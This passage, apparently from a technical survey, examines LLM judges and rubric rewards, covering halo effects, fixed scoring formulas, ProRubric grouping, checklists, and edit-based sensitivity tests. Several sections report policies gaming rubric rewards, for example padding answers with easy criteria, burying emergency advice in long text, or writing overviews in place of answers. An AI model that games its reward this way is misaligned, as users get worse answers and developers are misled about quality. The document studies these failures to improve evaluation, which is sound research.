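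The two studies differ too much to compare directly. Cao and colleagues used 87 attributes instead of five criteria, and a choice between two answers instead of a five-step verdict. Even so, the particular prompt and software probably explain much of DeepSeek's extreme figure. The newer study still doesn't show that current judges are consistent, since the 87 attributes fail to predict 13% of choices for even the most predictable judge.

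Developers can avoid the problem of weights by looking for verdicts that no sensible weights would allow. If a grader scores answer A at least as high as B on every criterion, and higher on at least one, it shouldn't prefer B overall. All eight of the invented verdicts would pass this test. The test can't assess pairs in which each answer scores higher on some criterion, but any failure it finds is either a contradiction or evidence that the grader is using a ground outside the rubric.

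### When a high figure means little

A grader can also get a perfect $R^2$ by basing its score on each criterion on its overall impression. Suppose it finds one answer generally impressive and writes 4 for urgency, 4 for explanation and 4 overall, then finds another answer poor and writes 2 for all three. Its $R^2$ is 1, but the scores for urgency and explanation contain no information that the overall score lacks. Some of GPT-4o-mini's 74% may come from this.

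Averaging over many answers can also raise $R^2$. Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into one Elo-style rating per model. Feuer and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.998 after this step and concluded that the conversion hides the disorder in the individual verdicts. The small number of models may matter more than the averaging. The first set contained 11 models besides the baseline. With one row per model, five criteria made of random numbers would be expected to give an $R^2$ of about 0.5, and the 20 terms of the longer equation would fit any 11 ratings exactly.

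A good fit doesn't even show that a judge used its own scores, since its verdicts can also be derived from scores it never gave. Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's attribute readings with the majority reading of all 19 judges and refitted the weights. Average accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 82.0%, and for five judges it rose. The most likely reason is that the readings and the choices both track real differences between the answers, so one judge's readings can substitute for another's.

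To identify a halo, a researcher has to separate it from real differences in quality. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on five skills. The raw correlations between skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges, compared with 0.64 for human scores. Good writers tend to have several skills at once, so these correlations could arise without a halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that accounts for each essay's general quality, each judge's severity and the difficulty of each skill, and correlated what was left over. The remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

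Some halo remained, then, but it may be no worse than in people. Two sets of English essays came with scores from two trained raters on each of several traits:

| Leftover correlation between traits | Essay set 7 | Essay set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Two trained raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The planned comparison had found a slight difference in the opposite direction, and this comparison was made later. The result also depends heavily on how it is calculated, because the same human raters had leftover correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people.

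Asking about each skill in a separate call cut the median halo among six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge didn't improve. Separate questions can also reveal real trade-offs. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, 19 judges compared two replies about home workouts. All 19 found reply B more specific, and all 18 with a stable reading found A more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 over which reply was better overall.

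### The weights people state and the weights they use

Psychologists have long studied whether people's ratings match their stated priorities, using a method called policy capturing. A person rates many cases, such as job applicants, each described by a few facts like test scores, grades and years of experience. The researcher uses regression to estimate how much each fact counted in the ratings. The person also states how much each fact counted, often by dividing 100 points among the facts.

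In a 1971 review of research on human judgment, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that a weighted sum of the facts people were given usually predicted their ratings well, but that the weights differed from the ones people said they used. People overestimated how much they relied on minor facts and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. An AI grader whose verdicts don't match its stated priorities therefore has a fault that is also common in people.

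Policy capturing has an advantage over schematic adherence because the researcher supplies the facts. A judge's general impression can change the score they give for style, but not an applicant's test score. The researcher can also choose cases in which the facts vary independently. When two criteria nearly always rise and fall together, a regression can't be used to tell which one the judge relied on. It may predict the verdicts well even though its weights are close to arbitrary.

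LLM judges seem to have their own stable weights for the criteria. Cao and colleagues fitted weights to two random halves of each judge's choices, and the corrected correlation between the two sets of weights was at least 0.91. The average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.61. With the same majority readings as input, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who replaced one model with the other would therefore change the standard even if the rubric stayed the same.

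The judges' choices imply these weights. Cao and colleagues didn't ask judges to state any weights, so the study doesn't show how well a judge's stated weights match the implied ones. Feuer and colleagues did ask judges in their prompt to consider the weights, but didn't compare the judges' reflections with the regression.

Naming criteria in the prompt gives a developer only limited control over how a judge decides. Cao and colleagues gave four judges rubrics based on the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels, which came from people, other models or existing benchmarks. All four judges then agreed with the labels more often. Three judges' implied weights also moved closer to the weights that best fit the labels, but Qwen3.5-4B's moved further away. All four judges' choices became two to four percentage points harder to predict from their earlier attribute readings.

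### Limiting the effect instead of removing the cause

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, take a different approach. Published in March 2026, it leaves the judge as it is and adjusts its scores so that biases have less effect on them:

1. The judge scores a fixed batch of answers.
2. The developer makes changes that shouldn't matter, such as new formatting, and measures how far the scores typically move. Call this distance $\Delta$.
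3. The method pulls every score toward a central value, multiplying its distance from the center by a factor $\alpha$ of at most 1.
4. It adds a little random noise to each score.

Let $D$ be the batch, $D'$ the same batch after one such change, and $M$ the whole procedure, which returns a list of adjusted scores. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\lVert M(D) - M(D') \rVert > \tau\right] \le \delta$$

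With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, there is at most a 1% chance that the two lists are more than 0.5 apart. The proof splits $\delta$ equally between the judge's own movement and the added noise, and requires

$$\tau > \alpha \, \Delta \sqrt{2/\delta}$$

A developer can always meet this condition by making $\alpha$ small enough, however biased the judge is. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all answers approach the same score.

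For schematic adherence, the researchers use $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ as the distance. They take $R^2$ from the 2025 study, so this is not a replication. GPT-4o-mini's value is 0.51, and with the settings above $\alpha$ must be below 0.07, so two answers that were two points apart end up less than 0.14 apart. The calculation is also questionable, because $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ comes from a regression on unaltered answers and doesn't measure how far any score moves when something changes. The guarantee is more convincing for formatting, where the researchers reformatted answers and scored them again.

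The adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the originals, which Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar present as preserved signal. But pulling scores toward a center never changes their order, so a verdict that ignored the criteria before the adjustment still ignores them. The researchers don't claim that the adjusted scores are accurate, or that the judge considers everything it should. The guarantee covers one batch and the kinds of change the developer measured, plus unknown biases whose effect is no larger, but it doesn't limit the effect of a larger bias that nobody measured. A grader that just counted words would do well, because new formatting hardly changes the word count.

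The method would help even less in training a policy. GRPO rescales the ratings within each group, so shrinking every gap by the same factor changes nothing, and the method would only add noise.

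## Computing the rating from criteria by a fixed formula

A developer can keep an overall rating consistent with the criterion scores by computing it from them with a fixed formula. The grader judges only individual criteria, and a few lines of code combine its scores into the rating. This ties the rating to its grounds more tightly than any prompt can, because the language model plays no part in the last step.

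Zhang and colleagues give the usual formula. For a question with $K$ criteria, let $w_k$ be the points for criterion $k$, and let $z_k$ be 1 if the grader marks it true and 0 if not. The answer's rating is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The score is the total points for every criterion marked true, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available, so a perfect answer gets 1.

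The chest-pain rubric gives five points for urging an emergency call, two for asking about symptoms, two for explaining possible causes, and minus four for asserting a certain diagnosis. The positive points add up to nine. Answer A only urges the call, so it gets 5/9, or 0.56. Answer B asks about symptoms and explains causes but never mentions an emergency call, so it gets 4/9, or 0.44, and correctly ranks below A.

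Suppose the developer then adds a criterion worth two points for describing the tests a hospital might run, and only B meets it. The positive points now add up to 11, so A gets 5/11 (0.45) and B gets 6/11 (0.55). The answer without the emergency call now scores higher, even though neither answer has changed, the call is still worth five points and the grader has made no mistake.

Researchers use slightly different versions of the formula. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) phrase faults as things to avoid and divide by the sum of all the weights. The last line of the original chest-pain rubric would then give four points for *not* asserting a certain diagnosis, and A and B would get 9/13 and 8/13. This raises every answer's total by the same four points, so GRPO would compute the same advantages as before. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version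 that raises any negative rating to zero. This can affect training, because an answer that only asserts a diagnosis would tie with an empty one.

### What the formula guarantees

If two answers to the same question get the same verdict on every criterion, they get the same rating. An answer's length or confident tone can still affect the rating, but only by changing the verdict on some criterion. An answer that earns all the points another earns and meets a further positive criterion always gets the higher rating. A developer who disagrees with a rating can also identify which criterion caused it.

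But the formula doesn't make the criterion verdicts correct. If B sounds urgent and the grader wrongly credits it with urging the call, B's rating on the original rubric rises from 4/9 to 9/9. Even a grader with a 90% chance of judging each criterion correctly, independently of the others, would get all ten criteria of a rubric right for only about 35% of answers.

Using a fixed formula does not show that the weights are right or the list of criteria is complete. The chest-pain rubric has no line about burying the emergency call under a page of general advice, so a response that does this loses no points for it. Adding lines to fill such gaps changes how much each old line counts toward the total. The emergency call makes up 56% of the positive points in the original rubric, but it would make up only 8% in a rubric with 30 other lines worth two points each.

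### Results for Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested the formula on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared three ways of turning a rubric into a rating:

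- Explicit: the judge rules on each criterion and the formula combines the verdicts. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9.
- Implicit: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.
- Predefined: the formula combines verdicts on the same general criteria, such as concision, for every question.

The paper's best-known results are relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over training with a judge that had no rubric. These gains came from the implicit method, in which the judge decides how to weigh the criteria. The explicit method also improved on the untrained model, but by less. The predefined criteria did worse because they missed what mattered in each question. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but "brittle", and leave the choice to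 developers.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so part of the 31% gain may be specific to this grader. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

Two of the paper's example rubrics, each with a criterion labeled "pitfall", suggest one reason for the brittleness. In the science rubric, the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a rule about ionic compounds applies to boric acid. In the medical rubric, the criterion is "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's acidosis too fast. A good answer satisfies the science criterion and fails the medical one, so a formula that gives every pitfall the same sign will reward a fault in one of the two cases, whereas a judge that reads the whole rubric can work out what its author meant.

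Pitfalls made up 13% to 15% of the criteria, and removing them left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at predicting the mistakes that matter. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, but two apparently similar training runs in the paper differ by 1.3 points, so the increase may be noise.

### Checklists and labeled scores

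*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar formula to everyday requests. For each of 130,000 instructions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a list of yes-or-no questions with importance weights from 0 to 100. The same model then scores two answers from 0 to 100 on each item, repeating this 25 times, and the method averages the scores. Where a program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, the method averages the program's result with the model's score. The answer with the higher weighted average across items counts as the better one, and the model being trained learns from the resulting pairs.

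The researchers compared this with several other graders. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model obeys detailed instructions, and AlpacaEval tests general usefulness:

| Grader for the training pairs | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 |
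| ArmoRM, a reward model with labeled scores | 83.5 | 70.4 | 37.6 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because the judge, the scale and the number of samples are the same as with the checklist. Training without the checklist made the policy worse on all three tests. One example suggests why. When grading Spanish translations of a greeting, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. It gave the fragments 0 when it had the checklist.

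ArmoRM, from 2024, was an earlier attempt to make reward models less opaque. Instead of giving an answer one number, it gives several scores under separate labels, such as helpfulness and correctness, and combines them into a rating. But each score is still a learned number, and its label doesn't establish what it measures. Only ArmoRM can produce its "correctness" score, so a second grader can't apply the same criterion and disagree, as they could with a checklist question such as "Is the text in Spanish?" ArmoRM also uses the same labels for every instruction, while a checklist changes with the instruction.

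ArmoRM beat the checklist in three of four categories on RewardBench, which tests how often a grader picks the preferred answer, including reasoning (97.3 to 88.5) and safety (90.5 to 71.4). But the checklist was the only grader to improve the policy on all five of the study's benchmarks. In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that requires a direct response.

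### Scoring single steps

Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes them as a complement to such checks, which don't assess the reasoning behind an answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with the right answer were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with the wrong answer were right. A single rating for the whole solution rewards or penalizes all of its steps together.

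Their method gives each step its own rating:

1. The judge decides whether a solution meets each criterion and which numbered step the criterion concerns.
2. Each type of criterion has a fixed budget. Recommended steps share 0.8 points, mistakes share a penalty of 1.0, and unusually good ideas share 1.0.
3. Code adds up the points for each step and compares the total with the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem.
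4. The result raises or lowers the advantage for that step's text only. A separate part of the advantage depends on whether the final answer is right.

An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when the researchers trained it with Rubrics as Rewards. The corresponding figures for a 32-billion-parameter model were 75.8% and 73.1%. The comparison in step 3 is rough because the second step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the second step of another.

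Xie and colleagues also had the judge grade ten solutions ten times each. Its repeated verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time, and its repeated choices of step agreed 99.7% of the time. Two of the researchers annotated 664 criterion verdicts and agreed with the judge less often than it agreed with itself, on 89.3% of the verdicts and 80.7% of the step numbers. Since the judge hardly varies, repeating the runs would not remove most of these disagreements.

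The fixed budgets solve the problem of the added criterion in the chest-pain example. Suppose the emergency call has a budget of five points and all the other positive criteria share four. When the developer adds the criterion about hospital tests, each of the other three becomes worth 4/3 of a point. B meets all three but still gets only 4 of the 9 points, so A wins no matter how many criteria are added to that group.

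### When small merits outweigh an essential one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines how training a model on a weighted sum of criteria affects its medical advice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics of about 30 criteria. Its coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. But its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

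The researchers attribute this to some criteria being harder to meet than others. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while adding a reminder to drink water is easy. If both earn similar points, a policy can raise its rating faster by adding reminders.

They found this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the rating by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, a change no larger than a harmless paraphrase produced.

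Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer complies with every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the fault, and let $W_k$ be the total points in group $k$, ignoring minus signs. The rating is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

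In the chest-pain rubric, one group, worth nine points, might combine urging the call with not presenting a diagnosis as certain. The other, worth six, might combine the symptoms, causes and hospital tests. A then gets 9/15 and B gets 6/15.

Grouping also changes a policy's incentives, so that it gains most from improving on whichever criterion in a group it meets least often. Suppose a policy urges the call in 20% of its answers and avoids a certain diagnosis in 90%, independently of each other. Urging the call one percentage point more often raises the first group's expected points by 0.9% of its nine points, while avoiding the diagnosis one percentage point more often raises them by only 0.2%.

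Each group also has a failure clause, such as "presents the situation as non-urgent", that cancels its points. Language models write the groups before training begins. The results below are averages over three training runs, apart from the untrained model:

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
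| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Judge's single score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |

ProRubric recovers more than a third of the lost appropriateness and slightly raises coverage. But its appropriateness remains far below the untrained model's, and it does no better than having the judge give a single score, as in the implicit method of Gunjal and colleagues. In both studies, letting the judge weigh the criteria produced better policies than adding up separate verdicts.

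ProRubric loses part of the formula's guarantee. Code only adds up the group verdicts, and the judge gives each verdict after reading the group's criteria rewritten as one paragraph. Whether every criterion in a group has to hold therefore depends on how the judge reads that paragraph.

The last row of the table complicates the researchers' claim that aggregation is to blame. The extra criterion requires an answer to address the request, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it recovered almost as much appropriateness as grouping did, although the researchers don't count it as part of their method because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria. Many of the trained policy's answers may also have buried the essential advice instead of omitting it. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria,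 one of which is not to bury the emergency referral in a long text. A weighted sum allows this because the rubric lacks a criterion against it. A version with answers 42% shorter still scored only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the problem.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced all these scores. In a separate test, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Weighted sums did less harm outside medicine. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in all of these fields, but scored slightly lower on ResearchQA, where good answers must cover a lot.

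### Sums, vetoes and priority orderings

Even when criteria are grouped, other merits can outweigh an essential one. In one of the paper's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups. The group for recognizing the emergency carries 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it but passes the other three would get 174/233, or 75%.

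A veto would prevent that by giving zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. A priority ordering would compare answers on the essential criterion first and use the rest only to break ties. The table applies these rules to the chest-pain rubric with the added criterion about hospital tests. Answer C only explains possible causes:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
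| Groups | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Veto without the emergency call | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority to the emergency call | First | Second | Third |

The veto puts A first but makes B and C equal, although B is more useful. In training, all of a policy's answers to a question would tie at zero if none of them urged the call. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports such ties with a version of ProRubric that put all the criteria into a single group. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer had the same rating, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

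A veto also increases the effect of mistakes on the score. If the grader overlooks the call in an answer that meets every other criterion, a weighted sum on the expanded rubric still gives the answer 6/11, while a veto gives it 0. A veto also has a larger effect when the criterion is wrong for the case, as it is for the man in the hospital waiting room. Every answer that only tells him to alert a nurse would get 0.

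A priority ordering keeps A first without making B and C equal. A weighted sum can give the same order if the first criterion's weight is larger than the absolute values of all the other weights combined. Those add up to ten here, so the emergency call would need 11 points. But the developer has to recalculate the weights whenever the list grows, and they soon become very large if every criterion takes priority over all those below it. With 30 criteria and one point for the last, the first would need more than 500 million points.

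Large weights also cause trouble in GRPO. If only some answers in a group urge an emergency call, that difference accounts for nearly all the spread in the ratings, and the policy learns little about anything else. Two or three levels of priority would be more practical, though they work better for emergency calls than for weighing honesty against gentleness, where either may properly outweigh the other.

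Some criteria matter only if the answer meets another criterion. Explaining how to take a drug safely deserves no credit if the answer recommends the wrong drug. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions a method by Lv and colleagues that records such prerequisites and withholds credit when an answer hasn't met them. Someone has to annotate the prerequisites for each rubric, a step that ProRubric avoids.

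### Where the criteria come from

The formula takes the criteria as given, so the quality of the ratings depends on who wrote the criteria. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, nearly ten per conversation. Few developers could afford to have clinicians write that many for training.

Gunjal and colleagues trained three policies on 3,500 HealthBench questions, each with a different set of rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained with clinicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and the one trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. The test used clinicians' criteria, which should have favored the clinicians' rubrics if anything. All three policies learned from a single overall score given by the judge, so the comparison doesn't show which rubrics work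 best with the formula.

A rubric written from one reference answer inherits that answer's choices. In a medical example from the paper, the reference answer recommends about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over four hours, and the rubric lists this dose as essential. An answer that recommended a different dose would lose the points for that criterion, however well it defended its choice.

Checklists can also be based on what goes wrong in actual answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, four small Qwen models answered each instruction, and a larger model listed all the ways the answers could fail. On 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these checklists 56% of the time and checklists written from the instruction alone 38% of the time. The main difference was that 90% of the items in the answer-based checklists tested a single thing, compared with 68% in the others. Policies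 trained on the answer-based checklists also scored higher on FollowBench (75.3 against 72.8) and about the same on InFoBench.

OpenRubrics, a method from 2025, derives criteria from the differences between better and worse answers to the same question. Xie and colleagues do something similar for mathematics. GPT-5 solves each problem several times, a program separates the right solutions from the wrong ones, and GPT-5 then writes up to eight criteria that distinguish them. In one problem, $x + 1/y = 3$ and $y + 1/x = 4$, and the task is to find $xy + 1/(xy)$. Multiplying the equations gives $xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12$, so the answer is 10, and the rubric includes a warning against forgetting the 2. Another language model judged 98% of about 51,600 such criteria valid.

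Contrasts are less reliable for open-ended questions because no answer key separates the good answers from the bad. If people preferred the longer of two replies about chest pain, a model comparing them might attribute the preference to thoroughness, and the rubric would then reward length as if it were thoroughness. Contrasts also can't reveal a fault that all the answers share or one that none of them has. Xie and colleagues say their method targets errors the policy is likely to make, but the wrong solutions came from GPT-5, which may never make some of the mistakes that an 8-billion-parameter model often makes.

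## Changing one feature at a time to see what moves the rating

A fixed formula ties an answer's rating to the verdicts on its criteria, but a verdict can still depend on something the criterion doesn't mention. For example, a grader might mark "urges an emergency call" as true because the answer sounds urgent. A developer can check for this by editing the answer and grading it again on the same criterion. If the verdict stays true after the developer deletes the advice to call, it didn't depend on that advice. If the verdict turns false when the same advice appears in a calmer tone, the tone was affecting it. The original and edited answers form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature.

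Comparing answers that already exist is easier but less informative, because features tend to occur together. Answers that urge an emergency call may also be longer, so a grader that rewards length will rate them higher on average even if urging the call has no effect on the rating. Reward models can learn such associations in training. As *RRM* (2024) points out, if the longer answer won in 80% of the training pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by picking the longer answer.

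### When a verdict should change and when it shouldn't

Some edits should change the verdict and others shouldn't, so a developer needs two numbers. Let $J(x)$ be the grader's verdict on answer $x$, and let $Tx$ be the answer after edit $T$. Invariance, $S$, is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict alone:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{when the correct verdict stays the same}$$

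Sensitivity, $R$, is the share of relevant edits that change it:

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{when the correct verdict changes}$$

The criterion determines which edits are relevant. Making an answer more formal shouldn't affect a verdict on whether it urges an emergency call, but it may well affect a verdict on warmth. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because replacing "some" with "all" can make a claim false, while a complete rewrite can leave its meaning intact. (Swapping the order of two answers, or attaching a false author's name to one, also tests for irrelevant influences, but neither changes the answer itself.)

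Neither $S$ nor $R$ is enough by itself. A grader that always returns "true" has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that reversed its verdict after any edit would have an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Both graders are useless, and averaging $S$ and $R$ doesn't help, because both average 0.5, the same as a grader that tosses a coin.

Both numbers also depend on the chosen edits. A grader that counts words will barely react to new formatting, so its $S$ will be close to 1 unless the irrelevant edits include padding. Some verdicts would change on a repeat run without any edit, so an $R$ of 0.3 is unimpressive if the same grader changes its verdict after 25% of irrelevant edits.

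### Judges that miss overstated claims

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both numbers for seven LLM judges in four domains. They argue that research on judges had concentrated on invariance and neglected sensitivity. Their criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, the evidence might support the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. An edit can widen this claim to all basins, or strengthen it to say the method substantially and consistently improves performance.

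The test had four steps:

1. A language model made one edit of a specified type to a sentence.
2. A model from a different family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed.
3. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, each decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported.
4. Judges from other model families graded the sentences.

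Step 3 matters because language models often overlook these changes. In an earlier version of the test, the checking model also had to confirm that an edit strengthened the claim. In one check, it rejected all 12 strengthening edits, each time recognizing that the sentence had changed but judging that the change didn't matter. That requirement would have limited the test to edits that a model could already detect.

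The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it alone. The judges responded to them as follows:

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| *Widens the claim* | |
| Extends it to another domain | 44.5% |
| Strengthens a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Turns one observation into a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widens the population | 29.9% |
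| *Strengthens the claim* | |
| Drops the conditions of the observation | 37.9% |
| Adds a word such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| *Should not matter* | |
| Reorders the clauses | 8.4% |
| Makes the wording more formal | 5.3% |
| Changes the formatting | 2.9% |

On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The judges rarely changed a verdict when they shouldn't have, but they failed to change about two-thirds of the verdicts they should have. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, had an $R$ of 0.093.

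The judges detected 38.3% of widened claims and 26.2% of strengthened ones, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. The gap had the same direction for all seven judges, although for one it was only 0.3 points. Detection rates for the two categories overlap, because the judges detected dropped conditions, a form of strengthening, more often than two of the four kinds of widening. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues found that a different grouping of the edits fitted the data somewhat better. It seems safer to conclude that some overstatements are much harder for these judges to detect than others.

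Judges had the most trouble with removed hedges, which matter in medical answers. Changing "this may be a heart attack" to "this is a heart attack" presents a possible diagnosis as certain, which loses four points on the chest-pain rubric. A judge might do better on that criterion because it is directly about certainty.

The figure for invariance is probably too favorable. Chen and colleagues planned to test two edits that lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, but dropped them because the annotators disagreed too much about whether the claim had changed. The final test therefore had no irrelevant edit designed to change length, even though length is the best-known source of bias in graders.

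All seven judges also come from their makers' smaller or cheaper lines, so stronger models may be more sensitive. The abstract states that telling a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overstatement in opposite ways, but the researchers hadn't tested this. They also expect majority voting to raise $S$ without raising $R$, but hadn't tested that either.

### How the cutoff changes the result

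Many graders give a score, and the developer decides what score counts as a pass. That choice can change $S$ and $R$ even though the grader stays the same. Suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 10 on whether they urge an emergency call. It gives an original answer 8, a calmer version with the same advice 6, and a version without the advice 3. (These scores are invented.)

| Score needed to pass | Original (8) | Calmer tone (6) | No emergency call (3) |
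|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With a cutoff of 5, the grader responds correctly to both edits. With a cutoff of 7, it is too sensitive to tone, and with a cutoff of 2, it looks as if it ignores the missing advice. Yet the missing advice lowered the score by five points regardless of the cutoff. A policy could learn from that difference if it were trained on the raw scores, but not if it were trained on pass-or-fail verdicts with a cutoff of 2.

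Comparing two graders at their existing cutoffs is therefore misleading. Chen and colleagues prove that the grader with the higher $R$ can be the worse one. For example, one grader might have an $R$ of 0.9 and an $S$ of 0.1, while another has an $R$ of 0.1 and an $S$ of 0.95. If the developer adjusts the second grader's cutoff until its $R$ is also 0.9, its $S$ might be 0.15, which is still better than the first grader's.

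For this reason, Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a graded score and chose a separate cutoff for each one that kept $S$ at 0.90 or higher. This is fairer, but $S$ still differed between judges. It was 0.917 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.979 for Llama 4 Scout, so part of the difference in their sensitivity may come from Llama's stricter setting. GLM-4.7-Flash used at least seven different scores, but most of them so rarely that only two cutoffs were usable. Haiku's scores allowed nine cutoffs, but it gave the same score only 41% of the time when it regraded a sentence.

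### Tests that a grader can pass on style alone

Chen and colleagues think few people had noticed the lack of sensitivity because developers validate graders against labeled pairs. If the better answers also tend to have a particular length or style, a grader can agree with the labels without assessing quality.

They tested this with simple predictors that were not given the question. One used only an answer's length, another counted things like punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third used strings of three to five characters. They trained the predictors on part of each label set and tested them on the rest. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The best predictor matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot comparisons, and 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and its successor. It matched 54.7% in RM-Bench, whose designers wrote each answer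 in three styles to make style a poor guide. HelpSteer2, the fifth public set in the study, has no comparable figure because its answers were rated individually.

Removing one obvious cue doesn't necessarily solve the problem. RewardBench is designed to control for length, but the shorter answer is the preferred one in 59.7% of its pairs, so a grader that always chose the shorter answer would beat chance.

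Chen and colleagues propose reporting a label set's validation power:

$$\text{validation power} = \text{human agreement} - \text{agreement of the best surface predictor}$$

Both terms are corrected for chance. When the difference is close to zero, a grader's agreement with the labels is almost no evidence of whether it can judge quality, but high agreement is better evidence if the difference is large.

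The labels may still be right, because people may prefer longer answers for the useful information they contain. In that case, length predicts their votes without causing them. The third predictor used strings of characters, which carry some content as well as style. A grader that matches 85% of the votes in MT-Bench must be using something more than these predictors did. But that extra accuracy could come from widened claims, factual errors or anything else that differs between the answers, so only edits can show whether the grader responds to a particular ground.

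### Rewriting answers along named features

A scalar reward model has no stated criteria, but a developer can infer what it rewards by editing answers. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts with two answers that the reward model has ranked. GPT-4o then rewrites the winner to make it worse, or the loser to make it better, on one of 15 features, such as clarity, correctness or harmlessness. To keep the edit small, GPT-4o first identifies the words relevant to that feature, then mainly changes those.

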